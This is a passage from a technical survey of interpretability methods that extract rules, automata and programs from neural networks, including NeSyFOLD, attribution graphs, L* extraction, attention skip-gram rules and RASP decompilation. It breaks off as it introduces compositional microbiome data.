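Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons to detect harmful text and to steer a model's behaviour. They chose neurons by what they respond to and what they write. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, they were about as good as trained methods. An analyst who has labelled examples and only wants a detector is still better off training a classifier.

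Single entries of the residual stream are unlikely to mean much. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, and they all write to a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. That is 112 neurons for each number, so the vectors they write have to overlap. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that networks at or near full capacity use something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. Linsefors reasons that compression is needed more in the residual stream, and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.

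Using neurons to explain MLPs and learned directions to explain the residual stream fits the evidence better than using either unit everywhere. Korznikov and colleagues trained their SAEs on the residual stream, while the 2026 results in favour of neurons concern MLPs, so the findings hardly contradict each other. Neurons are the better starting point for an MLP because they are part of the network, they don't change with the seed of a second training run, and an analyst can switch them off without first accepting a reconstruction. The residual stream has no such ready-made unit, so some kind of learned direction is still necessary, although another run might not find the same one.

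Explaining some computations also requires a unit larger than one neuron. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* describes earlier work in which small sets of neurons do arithmetic by rules of thumb, such as detecting that a number lies in a certain range. Each neuron can be described simply, but none computes the answer alone.

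## How can activations be joined into rules and chains of steps?

The rule "IF *h₁* is on and *h₂* is off THEN 1" describes Grosse's XOR network in terms of its hidden neurons. The rule is understandable because each of those neurons has a simple meaning. Researchers have tried the same approach on larger networks. They turn hidden activations into conditions, learn rules over those conditions, and name each hidden unit after whatever activates it. A rule about photographs can then be written in terms of a bed or a mirror instead of pixels.

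### NeSyFOLD

Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2024), in *NeSyFOLD*, did this with convolutional networks that recognise scenes and traffic signs. NeSyFOLD keeps the network up to its last convolutional layer, whose neurons are usually called filters, and replaces everything after that with rules:

1. Run every training image through the network and reduce each filter's activation map to one number, its overall strength.
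2. Set a threshold for each filter, equal to 0.6 times its mean strength plus 0.7 times the standard deviation. Write 1 if the strength exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise.
3. Collect the results in a table with a row for each image and a column for each filter.
4. Learn rules that predict the class from the table, using an algorithm called FOLD-SE-M.
5. Label each filter that appears in the rules. Take the ten images that activate it most, from a collection in which people have marked the objects, and find the object that fills the largest share of the filter's region. Add any others that score nearly as high.

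FOLD-SE-M learns rules with exceptions, such as "birds fly unless they are penguins". The rules form an ordered list, and the first one that applies decides the class. In an earlier version of the paper, Padalkar, Wang and Gupta (2023) print a set for telling bedrooms from bathrooms. It begins:

- IF *bed4* is on and *mirror1* is off THEN bedroom.
- ELSE IF *countertop1* is on THEN bathroom.
- ELSE IF *bed7* is on THEN bedroom, unless *bathtub1* is on while *bed1* and *bed5* are off.
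- ELSE IF *bed3* is off THEN bathroom.

The numbers in the filter names distinguish filters with the same label. This set uses seven filters labelled "bed", and a reader can't tell from the rules how *bed4* differs from *bed7*. The set has eight rules and one exception. One of the rules assigns an image to "bedroom" if *bed3* is off, but it can never apply because the rule just before it already classifies every such image as a bathroom.

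Over five runs on this task, the rules were 92% accurate and matched the network on 93% of the test images, with an average of 28 conditions. The network was 97% accurate.

### ERIC

NeSyFOLD builds on *ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020). ERIC sets each filter's threshold to its mean strength and learns the rules with decision trees similar to C4.5. A person labels each filter by looking at ten images. For photographs of desert roads, forest roads and streets, ERIC produced 25 rules, including "IF there is a crowd and no grass THEN street".

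The table gives each method's fidelity, with the average number of conditions in brackets. The last column shows NeSyFOLD's results after extra training with Elite BackProp, which makes each class depend on only a few filters. The network accuracies are for NeSyFOLD's networks.

| Task | Network's accuracy | ERIC | NeSyFOLD | NeSyFOLD with Elite BackProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds of room | 97% | 89% (52) | 93% (28) | 93% (12) |
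| 3 kinds of room | 94% | 82% (118) | 85% (49) | 87% (16) |
| 5 kinds of room | 85% | 65% (171) | 67% (131) | 70% (30) |
| 10 kinds of room | 70% | 39% (208) | 46% (131) | 49% (65) |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 73% (626) | 75% (418) | 85% (99) |

NeSyFOLD's rules are clearly shorter than ERIC's. They are also more accurate, but the two methods started from different networks. Townsend and colleagues trained ERIC's networks from scratch, while NeSyFOLD's were pretrained on a large image collection. On desert roads, driveways and highways, ERIC's rules were 8.6 percentage points less accurate than its network, and NeSyFOLD's rules were 10 points below its own network. On desert roads, forest roads and streets, the losses were 4.4 and 4 points, respectively. NeSyFOLD's higher accuracy on these road scenes therefore seems to come from better networks rather than better rules.

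The longer rule sets are also harder to follow than their number of conditions would suggest. NeSyFOLD's printed rule set for five kinds of room has nine rules and 50 exceptions. To check whether the first rule applies, a reader may have to work through four levels of nested exceptions.

ERIC can also produce chains of steps by describing the filters in one layer with rules about the filters in the previous layer. Townsend and colleagues tried this on up to six layers. Accuracy fell as they added layers, and the number of conditions grew exponentially, much as DeepRED's rules multiplied.

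### What is lost when activations become 0 or 1

Suppose the filters for "bed" and "sink" both have a threshold of 9.5. Their strengths are 30 and 10 in one photograph, and 10 and 30 in another. The network can call the first a bedroom and the second a bathroom, but in the table both photographs have a 1 in each of these columns. If all the other columns match too, any rule set gives the two photographs the same class, so it must disagree with the network on at least one of them. Reducing each map to a single number also discards where in the image the filter fired.

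Fidelity falls as the number of classes grows. NeSyFOLD's fidelity was 93% for two kinds of room and 46% for ten. Poor network accuracy can't fully explain low fidelity, because fidelity was only 75% on traffic signs, where the network was 98% accurate.

Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, attribute most of the lost accuracy to rounding filter outputs to 0 or 1, and try to prevent this loss during training. They assign a few filters to each class. An extra term in the loss function pushes the outputs of those filters towards 1 on images of their class and towards 0 on all others, so rounding them afterwards changes little. Averaged over seven tasks, the accuracy gap between network and rules shrank from 12 percentage points to 3, and the number of conditions fell from 36 to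 17.

Assigning the filters at random, before they had learned anything about the task, gave the best results. A filter trained to fire only on bedrooms is nearly a bedroom detector. The rule "IF this filter is on THEN bedroom" is then accurate but explains very little, because the network has already classified the image by the time the rule applies.

Learned directions also lose information when they can only be on or off. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) trained transcoders with this restriction and put their output back into the original model, which raised the model's loss. The directions became easier to interpret on average, but not when those that fire often counted for more. The restricted transcoders had more directions that were almost always active, and these tended to be hard to interpret. The paper suggests that these directions carry the information that weak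 activations would normally hold.

### Labels that make a false rule read well

Fidelity doesn't measure whether the filters' labels are right. The rules use the filters' activations, so renaming every "bed" filter "lamp" would leave NeSyFOLD's fidelity at 93%. To test a rule as people read it, someone would have to mark which photographs contain a bed or a mirror, apply the rule to those marks, and compare its answers with the network's.

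Some of the published labels would fail such a test. In one NeSyFOLD rule set for desert roads, forest roads and streets, 15 of the 18 filters are labelled "building", including filters whose activation counts as evidence for a forest road or a desert road. This may be partly due to the scoring. Padalkar and colleagues call their score IoU, but they divide the overlap by the area of the filter's region instead of the combined area. The score therefore doesn't drop when an object extends beyond the filter's region, which favours objects that fill much of the picture.

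Their own check of the labels is lenient because it uses only images that the rules classified correctly, and it counts a label as right if at least one object it names is visible in the filter's region. Labels that name more objects are therefore more likely to count as right, just as the broad label "animal" fitted every top image of the neuron for dogs and wolves.

*Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers* (Padalkar and Gupta, 2025) adapts the method to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Three rules classified desert roads, forest roads and streets with 99% accuracy. The only rule for streets is "IF food cart THEN street". If the neuron labelled "food cart" detected food carts, the rules would miss every street without one, so the high accuracy is evidence that the label is wrong.

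Another of Padalkar and Gupta's rule sets classifies rooms as bedrooms, bathrooms or kitchens. Its first rule is "IF no shower screen THEN bedroom". Taken literally, this would classify nearly every kitchen as a bedroom, yet the rules for this task were also 99% accurate on average. Padalkar and Gupta acknowledge that some neuron labels can be misleading. Of the three neurons they show for this task, only one responds consistently to a single kind of object, a bed.

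However, an odd rule can still describe the network accurately. Townsend and colleagues defend "crowd and no grass" as a sensible test for a street in a network trained only on images of streets, forest roads and desert roads. In one case, the rule wrongly classed a photograph of people on a forest road as a street, and the network made the same mistake. The labels in "IF bed and no mirror THEN bedroom" are no more reliable just because the rule sounds more natural.

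### Explaining a network or replacing it

Padalkar and colleagues present NeSyFOLD's rules both as an explanation of the network and as a classifier to replace it. The rules should be judged by their fidelity to the network when they explain it, and by their accuracy when they replace it, since a replacement doesn't have to agree with the original.

Extracted rules can be accurate even when they rarely agree with the network. In one experiment with class-specific filters, Padalkar and colleagues trained the filters without the usual classification loss, so the network's own outputs were no better than chance. When classifying two kinds of room, the network was 50% accurate and the rules were 94% accurate. Over all seven tasks, the rules averaged 79% accuracy and 24% fidelity to the network. The rules can be more accurate than the network because the rule learner uses the correct labels. ERIC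 instead learns its rules from the network's outputs, which suits an explanation better.

The rules for vision transformers are also best seen as a replacement. Padalkar and Gupta remove the network's final layer, train a new layer of 128 neurons to be nearly on or off, and let the rules make the decision. They compare accuracy with that of an ordinary vision transformer but do not report fidelity. For 43 traffic signs, they obtain 43 rules with a total of 51 conditions, or roughly one neuron per sign.

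A replacement has an advantage for someone who can choose which model to use. If a hospital adopts the rules as its classifier, the rules themselves turn the filters' outputs into a diagnosis, and a doctor can look up which rule applied. However, the filters remain unexplained, and the rules don't explain a different network that another hospital already uses.

### XNNTab

Tables of measurements have no pixels for people to label, but their columns already have names. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, use those names to describe learned directions:

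1. Train an ordinary network on the table.
2. Train an SAE on its last hidden layer.
3. Retrain the output layer to work from the SAE's reconstruction, then merge it with the SAE's decoder. The score for class *c* becomes a weighted sum of the activations *zⱼ* of the learned directions:

$$\text{score}_c = \sum_j w_{cj}\,z_j$$

4. For each direction, collect the rows of the table that activate it strongly, and search for a rule over the original columns that covers as many of them as possible and no other rows.

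On census data, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, one direction has the rule "capital gain above 34,569". Another has "female, aged 18 or under, working at most 24 hours a week".

XNNTab keeps the activations as numbers, so it avoids the loss that affects NeSyFOLD. Its F1 score on the census data was 0.795, compared with 0.796 for the ordinary network. In recognising phases of a gesture, it scored 0.634, compared with 0.632 for the ordinary network and 0.448 for a decision tree.

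However, the rules only describe the directions and play no part in these predictions. They have perfect precision by design but often low recall. The rule about young women covers only 236 of the 978 people who strongly activate its direction. The direction affects the prediction just as much for the other 742, but the rule doesn't help explain why. The search also finds no rule for some directions, which still contribute to the score.

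Elhadri and colleagues call the model fully interpretable, but acknowledge that missing rules and large numbers of active directions limit its interpretability. On the census data, an average of 29 of the 64 directions are active for each person. With about two conditions per rule, a complete explanation of one prediction would have around 63 conditions. Activations are hardly sparse when the model predicts the type of forest on a plot of land, where 115 of 175 directions are active on average.

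Many of the rules are also nearly the same. For example, three of the census directions describe unmarried people with less education who are younger than about 38, 35 and 32, respectively. Each direction has its own weight in the score, so a reader has to add up the effects of three overlapping groups to see how being young and unmarried affects the prediction.

### Attribution graphs

Both NeSyFOLD and XNNTab explain only the last step, from a late hidden layer to the output. An attribution graph follows a computation through many layers of a language model, for one prompt at a time. *Circuit Tracing*, which Anthropic published in March 2025, builds the graph as follows:

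1. Train a cross-layer transcoder to replace the neurons in the model's MLPs with learned directions.
2. Run the prompt and record which directions are active.
3. Freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, at their values for this prompt. Freeze the factors that rescale the activations too. As rakaar, in *Paper of the Day*, explains, the effects of learned directions on one another then become linear.
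4. Calculate how much each active direction contributes to each later one and to the output. Remove the weak links and group directions with similar meanings.

Because the effects are linear, they simply add up. If *aₛ* is the activation of an earlier direction *s*, and *wₛₜ* is the strength of its connection to a later direction *t* on this prompt, the total input to *t* is

$$\text{input}_t = b_t + \sum_s a_s\,w_{st}$$

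Each term *aₛwₛₜ* is one link in the graph, and *bₜ* is a constant.

In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Willison describes a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, that applies the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In its best-known example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Directions for Dallas activate directions for Texas, while the word "capital" activates directions that promote the name of a capital city. The Texas and capital-city directions both activate directions that promote "Austin". The graph also has a weaker link straight from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a direct association.

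The graph's main contribution is the intermediate step, Texas. A ranking of the input words could put "Dallas" and "capital" at the top, but it could not include Texas, which isn't in the prompt.

The links into a direction still only rank its inputs, so they have the same ambiguity as a ranking of input features. Suppose Texas contributes 0.7 to the Austin direction and "name a capital" contributes 0.6. If the direction needs a total above 1 to become active, both are necessary and the step is an AND. If it needs only 0.5, either is enough and the step is an OR. The links look the same in both cases, so an analyst also has to know the threshold. Turning the graph into a general rule, such as "IF Texas and a capital THEN Austin", would also require checking many other prompts.

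The method gave satisfying insight on only about 25% of prompts, according to Knowledge Atlas's notes on the paper. Examples like the one about Dallas presumably come from that quarter, so they show the method at its best. Anthropic itself writes in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) that the graphs "(partially) reveal" the steps a model took.

Part of what is missing appears in the graph as error nodes, which the PyPI page for the open-source software *circuit-tracer* lists alongside learned directions and input tokens. An error node stands for the part of an MLP's output that the transcoder failed to reproduce. It can have strong links to later directions, but the graph doesn't explain where its value came from. Knowledge Atlas adds that graphs are harder to read when a direction's role is to prevent an output.

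The graph also describes the transcoder's computation rather than the MLPs'. With the error nodes included, the two produce the same output on the prompt, but they could compute it differently. Checking this requires interventions on the original model. Retraining the transcoder could also change the graph, since many transcoder units depend on the random seed.

Freezing the attention patterns also leaves out how the model computes them. The graph can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the sentence, but not why the model attended to "Dallas". For some prompts, where the model attends largely determines its answer. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs four months later to explain attention patterns through pairs of learned directions, one at the attending token and one at the token it attends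 to.

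## Can rules describe how a network handles sentences and sequences?

Most of the rules so far test fixed inputs, such as a certain pixel or the activity of a certain gene. In sentences, the decisive word can appear in different positions. "Good" is the fourth word of "The film was good" but the fifth word of "The film was really good", so a rule about the fourth word works for only one of them. A rule can instead check whether "good" appears anywhere, but then it ignores word order and can't distinguish "The film was good, not bad" from "The film was bad, not good".

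### Context, length and unseen combinations

Negation shows how much a word's effect can depend on its context. Suppose a network labels four short reviews correctly:

| | "good" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| The film was … | Positive | Negative |
| The film was not … | Negative | Positive |

Replacing "good" with "bad" turns the label negative in the first row and positive in the second, so the average effect of the change is zero. Because the table is XOR with the labels swapped, a greedy tree learner can't find a useful first split. Ordinary text is less balanced, so a tree would probably split on "good" and "bad" there. It would then need exceptions for "not", "never", "hardly" and every other way of reversing a statement.

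Rules over a fixed list of inputs also cannot cover sequences longer than that list. For example, none of the 524,288 rules for parity on 20 inputs covers a sequence of 21.

Most combinations of words never occur in any data set. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten words. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* that a check that only runs a model on inputs may, in the worst case, have to try every possible sequence. High fidelity on a sample of real sentences is therefore weak evidence of fidelity on unfamiliar combinations.

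### Finite automata

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time. It keeps a list of activations, its hidden state, and updates the list after each symbol. A finite automaton also reads one symbol at a time, but it can only be in one of a fixed number of states. Two states are enough to check whether a word made of *a*'s and *b*'s has an even number of *a*'s:

| Current state | After reading *a* | After reading *b* | Accept if the word ends here? |
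|---|---|---|---|
| Even (start) | Odd | Even | Yes |
| Odd | Even | Odd | No |

On the word *abba*, the automaton moves from Even to Odd, stays there for both *b*'s, and returns to Even, so it accepts the word. Each transition is a short rule, such as "IF the state is Even and the next symbol is *a* THEN the state becomes Odd". The four transitions handle words of any length because the automaton reuses them at every position.

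Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, extracted such automata from trained networks. They used L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. If a network has learned the even-number task perfectly, the extraction goes like this:

1. Run the network on the empty word, *a* and *b*. It accepts the empty word and *b*, and rejects *a*.
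2. Add a second state, because *a* and the empty word got different answers and so can't lead to the same state.
3. Run the network on *aa* and *ab* to find out where the second state leads. The network accepts *aa*, so *a* leads back to the first state. It rejects *ab*, so *b* changes nothing.
4. Propose the two-state automaton, since every transition now has a destination.
5. Search for a word on which the automaton and the network disagree. If there is one, use it to add states and fill in their transitions.

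Step 5 is the difficult one because there are infinitely many words to check and random sampling easily misses the rare ones that matter. Weiss and colleagues use the network's hidden states to guide the search. They divide the space of possible hidden states into regions and treat each region as one state of a second, rougher automaton. When the two automata disagree about a word, the researchers run the network on that word to see which automaton is wrong. If the L\* automaton is wrong, the word goes back to L\* as a counterexample. If the rougher automaton is wrong, one of its regions contains hidden states that behave differently from each other, and a small classifier splits that region.

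The procedure ends when the two automata agree or time runs out. Their agreement doesn't prove that either one matches the network. But each state in the final automaton is there because the network treats specific words differently, so the automaton is never more complicated than the network's behaviour requires.

### What the automata recovered

The method worked well on small artificial languages. It recovered all seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of languages over 0 and 1 whose automata need at most five states, in under two seconds each. Weiss and colleagues also trained networks on 54 randomly generated languages and extracted an automaton identical to the original for 36 of them. An older method, which cuts the range of every hidden activation in two, did not finish within 1,000 seconds on networks for ten-state languages, and its partial automata often had more than 60,000 states.

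Balanced parentheses were harder. No finite automaton can recognise them at every depth, because it would need a separate state for each number of open parentheses. With each counterexample, the automaton that L\* extracted handled one more level of nesting, and it reached eight levels within the 400-second limit. The search also found an unbalanced sequence that the network accepted, although the network had made no mistakes on about 44,600 training sequences.

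Extraction failed completely on a network trained to recognise simple email addresses. The network was 100% accurate on its training and test sets, but the search soon found that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. After three minutes, L\* produced an automaton with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training data was close to random guessing. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton could represent what the network had learned. The failed extraction was still useful because it exposed errors that the 2,000-example test set had missed.

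In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) extracted computer programs instead of automata. They noticed that the hidden states of small recurrent networks often form tight clusters. A network that adds binary numbers, for example, had four clusters, one for each combination of the output bit and the carry bit. Their method, MIPS, replaces the clusters with bits or whole numbers, tabulates how these change at each step, and searches for a short formula that fits the table. It produced a fully correct Python program for 32 of 62 tasks. They included only tasks that a network had learned perfectly, so the failures on the other 30 come from the extraction.

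Language models now use transformers, which have no single hidden state that passes from word to word. *Moving Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2025) mentions one attempt to extract finite automata from transformers anyway. Agarwal and colleagues propose a conversion to weighted automata, whose transitions carry numbers that let the automaton assign a probability to each sequence. The conversion covers a transformer with a single layer. It starts from a table of the model's output for every pair of a beginning and an ending up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and at most two words in each beginning and ending, that table would have about six billion billion entries. The construction also includes an intermediate recurrent network that needs the last word's attention query before it reads the first word.

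### How an attention head splits into pairs

In a transformer, attention heads move information between positions. For the current position *t*, a head gives each position *i* up to and including *t* a weight *aₜᵢ*, and outputs a weighted average of what it reads there:

$$\mathbf{y}_t = \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\,W_V\mathbf{x}_i, \qquad a_{t,i} = \frac{e^{s_{t,i}}}{\sum_{i' \le t} e^{s_{t,i'}}}, \qquad s_{t,i} = (W_Q\mathbf{x}_t)\cdot(W_K\mathbf{x}_i)$$

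Here **x***ᵢ* is the list of activations at position *i*, and the three matrices *W* are fixed after training. The matrix *W_Q* produces a "query" from the current position, and *W_K* produces a "key" from each position that the current one can attend to. The weights *aₜᵢ* add up to 1.

Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, turn this computation into rules. They first use an SAE to write each **x***ᵢ* as a sum of learned directions **d***ₖ*, where *fₖ*(**x***ᵢ*) is how active direction *k* is at position *i*. They ignore the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Substituting the sum into the attention score gives one term for each pair of directions:

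$$s_{t,i} \approx \sum_{q,k} f_q(\mathbf{x}_t)\,f_k(\mathbf{x}_i)\,A_{qk}, \qquad A_{qk} = (W_Q\mathbf{d}_q)\cdot(W_K\mathbf{d}_k)$$

A second SAE, trained on the head's output, provides the directions to explain. Let **u** be the vector that this SAE uses to detect one of them. The direction is active when **u** · **y***ₜ* is high, and the same substitution gives

$$\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{y}_t \approx \sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i} \sum_k f_k(\mathbf{x}_i)\,V_k, \qquad V_k = \mathbf{u}\cdot W_V\mathbf{d}_k$$

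*A_qk* measures how strongly *q* at the current position attends to *k* at another, and *Vₖ* measures how much *k* then raises or lowers the output direction. Both depend only on the weights of the network and the SAEs, so a rule built from them is meant to apply to any text, unlike the attribution graphs of the previous section, which each describe a single prompt.

### Skip-gram, absence and counting rules

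If *A_qk* and *Vₖ* are both high, the output direction becomes active when *k* appears somewhere in the text and *q* is at the current position. Friedman and colleagues call this a skip-gram rule and write it as "[*k*] … [*q*] → output". One direction in the first layer of GPT-2 small follows the rule "[If] … [then]" and is active at "then" in sentences such as "If that's his attitude, then". The rule works at any distance between *k* and *q*, so it needs no separate version for each position.

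An absence rule describes a word that switches the output direction off. Another direction in the same layer follows "[://] … [com]" and is active at the end of web addresses, unless "twitter" appears in the text. The word "com" attends to "twitter" even more strongly than to "://", but "twitter" contributes almost nothing to the output. Because the attention weights add up to 1, attention to "twitter" reduces the attention to other words. Suppose *eˢ* is 3 for "://" and 2 for all the other words together, so "://" gets 60% of the attention. Adding "twitter" with an *eˢ* of 5 cuts that to 30%.

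Top-activating examples would hide this exception, because none of them would contain a Twitter link.

Counting rules depend on how often something occurs. A third direction in the first layer tends to be more active when "games" appears several times. To see how attention can count, suppose each "games" has an *eˢ* of 1, a marker at the start of the text has an *eˢ* of 4 and contributes nothing to the output, and every other word has a negligible *eˢ*. Then *n* copies of "games" receive *n*/(*n* + 4) of the attention, which is 20% for one copy, 33% for two and 43% for three. If the output direction becomes active at 40%, the rule is "IF 'games' appears at least three times". A head can also compare two counts by giving one word a positive *Vₖ* and another an equally large negative one.

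Skip-gram rules can separate the two reviews with identical words, since "[not] … [bad]" matches only "The film was good, not bad". But the pattern also matches "The film was not long, but bad", where "not" doesn't apply to "bad". Rules can distinguish these two uses of "not" only if the learned directions already contain information about sentence structure.

### Results on GPT-2 small

Friedman and colleagues trained an SAE with 2,048 directions on the output of every attention head in GPT-2 small and sampled 100 directions per head. The input SAE has 24,576 directions, so each output direction has about 600 million possible pairs. They narrowed these to 10,000 by taking the 100 input directions with the highest *Vₖ* and, for each, the 100 directions that attend to it most. They then ranked the pairs either by their weights or by their estimated effect on a small set of texts. The description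 of an output direction is a list of the best pairs joined by OR.

About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most of the SAE directions well. Ranking the pairs by their effect found more of the active cases with fewer rules, but it also produced more false alarms. Directions in later layers needed more rules and were still described less well. Friedman and colleagues suggest that SAE directions may be poor building blocks in those layers.

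The test had the same weakness as earlier tests of neuron descriptions. It compared the passages that activated a direction most strongly with random passages that didn't activate it at all, and left out those that activated it less strongly. For the "[If] … [then]" direction, even the rule "the text contains 'If'" might do well, because most short passages don't contain the word. According to the appendix, this kind of test favours recall over precision. It is also a poor test of whether skip-gram rules need exceptions, since few of the random passages would contain both "://" and "twitter".

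The paper gives several figures for how common absence rules are. In the first layer, they affect over a fourth of the directions according to the abstract, and over a third of the directions with skip-gram rules according to the introduction. The results section gives a majority, apparently across all layers. According to the appendix, which charts the share for each layer, the share grows in higher layers, so the figures are compatible if the first layer is well below average.

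All of these shares may overstate the importance of absence rules. A direction counts as having one if any of the 24,576 input directions attracts more attention than the best skip-gram partner and has a negative *Vₖ*, however small. With so many candidates, some will qualify by chance. In actual text, only 5% to 25% of the passages that matched a skip-gram rule also contained the interfering word. An intervention gives better evidence that the effect is real. When Friedman and colleagues inserted the interfering word into passages one to four times, the average activation in the first layer fell further with each copy. They found only a few examples of counting rules and did not estimate how common these are.

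One hundred rules for one direction are also a lot to read. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and describing them all at 100 rules per direction would take about 29 million rules and still leave out the MLPs. The conditions translate directly into words only in the first layer. In later layers, they refer to learned directions that also need explaining.

Each rule also treats a pair of directions as if it acted alone, although the attention score adds up many pairs. The pairing of "if" and "then" might raise the score while a large distance between the words lowers it. In other cases, one direction determines where a head attends and another determines what it copies. For example, a head might attend to the previous word but respond only if that word is an adjective. The search for pairs can miss such rules because it relies on the same direction determining both.

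*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses similar scores to find directions that send most of their attention to a few others, or that receive a lot of attention. It divides each direction's attention among all the directions in the dictionary, whereas a network processing real text divides attention only among the words present.

### Small transformers as short programs

A program can combine several attention steps, which a list of separate rules can't. In 2021, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced RASP, a small programming language whose operations match those of a transformer. "Select" chooses which positions to read, "aggregate" averages the values at those positions, and other operations transform each position separately.

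In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) recover programs of this kind from ordinary trained transformers. They first rewrite the whole network as a program, with a separate variable for each path that information can take through the layers. To do this, they have to replace layer normalisation, which rescales the activations, with a fixed linear operation. They then remove every line that doesn't affect the output, and try to replace the remaining matrices with simple operations such as "the key equals the query".

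For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent character in a string, the reduction shortens the full program from 16,201,616 lines to three. The three-line program counts how often each character occurs and outputs the one with the highest count. Ten single-layer networks, trained on this task from different random seeds, all produced the same program.

Another program copies a list of numbers in which no number repeats. One attention step labels each position with the number before it. A second step finds the position whose label matches the current number and outputs the number there. If the list is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the network has just written 23, it finds the position labelled 23, which contains 6. Researchers call this mechanism an induction head and have also found it in real language models.

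Huang and colleagues trained the networks on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They considered a program successful if it matched the network's answer at every scored position on at least 90% of inputs.

| | Network worked on longer inputs | Program recovered | Network failed on longer inputs | Program recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
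| 17 formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic failures were parity, binary addition and copying strings with repeated symbols. On parity, which a two-state automaton computes perfectly, the best transformer was 94% accurate on short inputs but 63% on the longest. The method recovered programs for three of the seven Tomita grammars, while Weiss and colleagues had recovered all seven from recurrent networks. The tasks that are easy for transformers differ from those that are easy for automata, so a short automaton for a task doesn't guarantee that a transformer has learned anything equally short.

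Huang and colleagues argue that a network that fails on longer inputs probably has no short program to find. This plausibly explains some of the method's failures, but not all of them. Six networks were nearly perfect on short inputs but failed on long ones. The method worked for three of them when the program only had to match the network on short inputs, though such a program can't explain why the network fails on long ones. The method also failed on five of the formal languages where the network did work on longer inputs, because the network needed its original layer normalisation.

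Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, avoid this difficulty by designing a transformer that is easy to translate. Its attention heads copy single numbers from one position to another, and its small MLPs usually take only two inputs each. After training, a search program finds a formula for each MLP. For the XOR of the last two bits, the result simplifies to

$$y_t = x_t + x_{t-1} - 2x_tx_{t-1}$$

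which is exactly right. The extracted programs were fully accurate on 20 of 24 tasks with whole numbers, including parity. MIPS had solved 21 of the same tasks with recurrent networks, but the new method also handles continuous quantities, such as the height of a falling object. Like the networks with exact logical neurons, this transformer has to be trained from scratch.

### The distance to large language models

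The networks that Huang and colleagues decompiled had one to four layers and a residual stream of at most 256 dimensions, or a few million parameters. Their method also assumes an older way of representing word positions than most current language models use. By the paper's formula, a network with 28 layers of 24 heads would start with more than 10³⁹ variables. The method never writes out the full program, but it would still have to find a short program within that full one, if a short one exists.

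Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) come closest to real language models in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, though their goal is narrower. They showed a language model examples of where an attention head attends and asked it to write a Python program that predicts the head's attention from the text alone. They then compared the predicted weights with the real ones, using a version of IoU for numbers (the sum of the smaller value in each pair divided by the sum of the larger). For each head, they kept the best program from the whole collection.

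In Llama-3B, which has 672 heads, the best programs had an average IoU of 79%. For GPT-2 small, the main text gives 69% and the appendix 61%. For over 95% of GPT-2's heads, the best program was written for a different head. This suggests that the collection contains some widely useful patterns, and that the programs the language model wrote for a head rarely captured what was distinctive about it.

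Hayes and colleagues also replaced the models' real attention weights with the programs. Replacing a quarter of the heads raised perplexity by as little as 16% on average, which corresponds to lowering the probability of the correct next word by about 14%. Scores on question-answering tests hardly changed until the team had replaced 30–40% of the heads.

However, many of the successful programs mostly attend to the first word, and heads that do this often contribute little. In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, replacing up to about a quarter of the heads with programs was no better than switching them off. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, the programs did clearly better than switching the heads off, so some of them capture attention that matters. But the programs only predict where a head attends. The original network still computes what the head copies from there and what the MLPs do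 with it.

Huang and colleagues doubt that a simple program could describe a whole language model, because its training data cover so many kinds of knowledge and grammar. They find it more plausible that a language model contains short programs for particular tasks, such as copying, and leave the search for them to future work.

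## What changes when the inputs are shares of a whole?

The effect of a word in a sentence depends on the words around it. When inputs are shares of a fixed total, even their values depend on each other, because one share can rise only if another falls.

The gut microbiome, the community of bacteria and other microbes in the intestine, is a common source of such compositional data. Researchers sequence the DNA in a stool sample and count how many fragments, or reads, come from each type of bacterium. Austin and Korem (2025) explain in *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features* that the total number of reads is usually arbitrary, so only the shares carry information. Przymus, Rykaczewski and colleagues (2025) state in *Deep learning in microbiome analysis* that relative abundances and similar normalised values are the most common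 form of data in human microbiome studies.

Suppose a gut contains three kinds of bacteria:

| | Amounts | Shares | First ÷ second | First ÷ third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100, 100, 200 | 25%, 25%, 50% | 1 | 0.5 |
| The third doubles | 100, 100, 400 | 16.7%, 16.7%, 66.7% | 1 | 0.25 |
| The first two halve | 50, 50, 200 | 16.7%, 16.7%, 66.7% | 1 | 0.25 |

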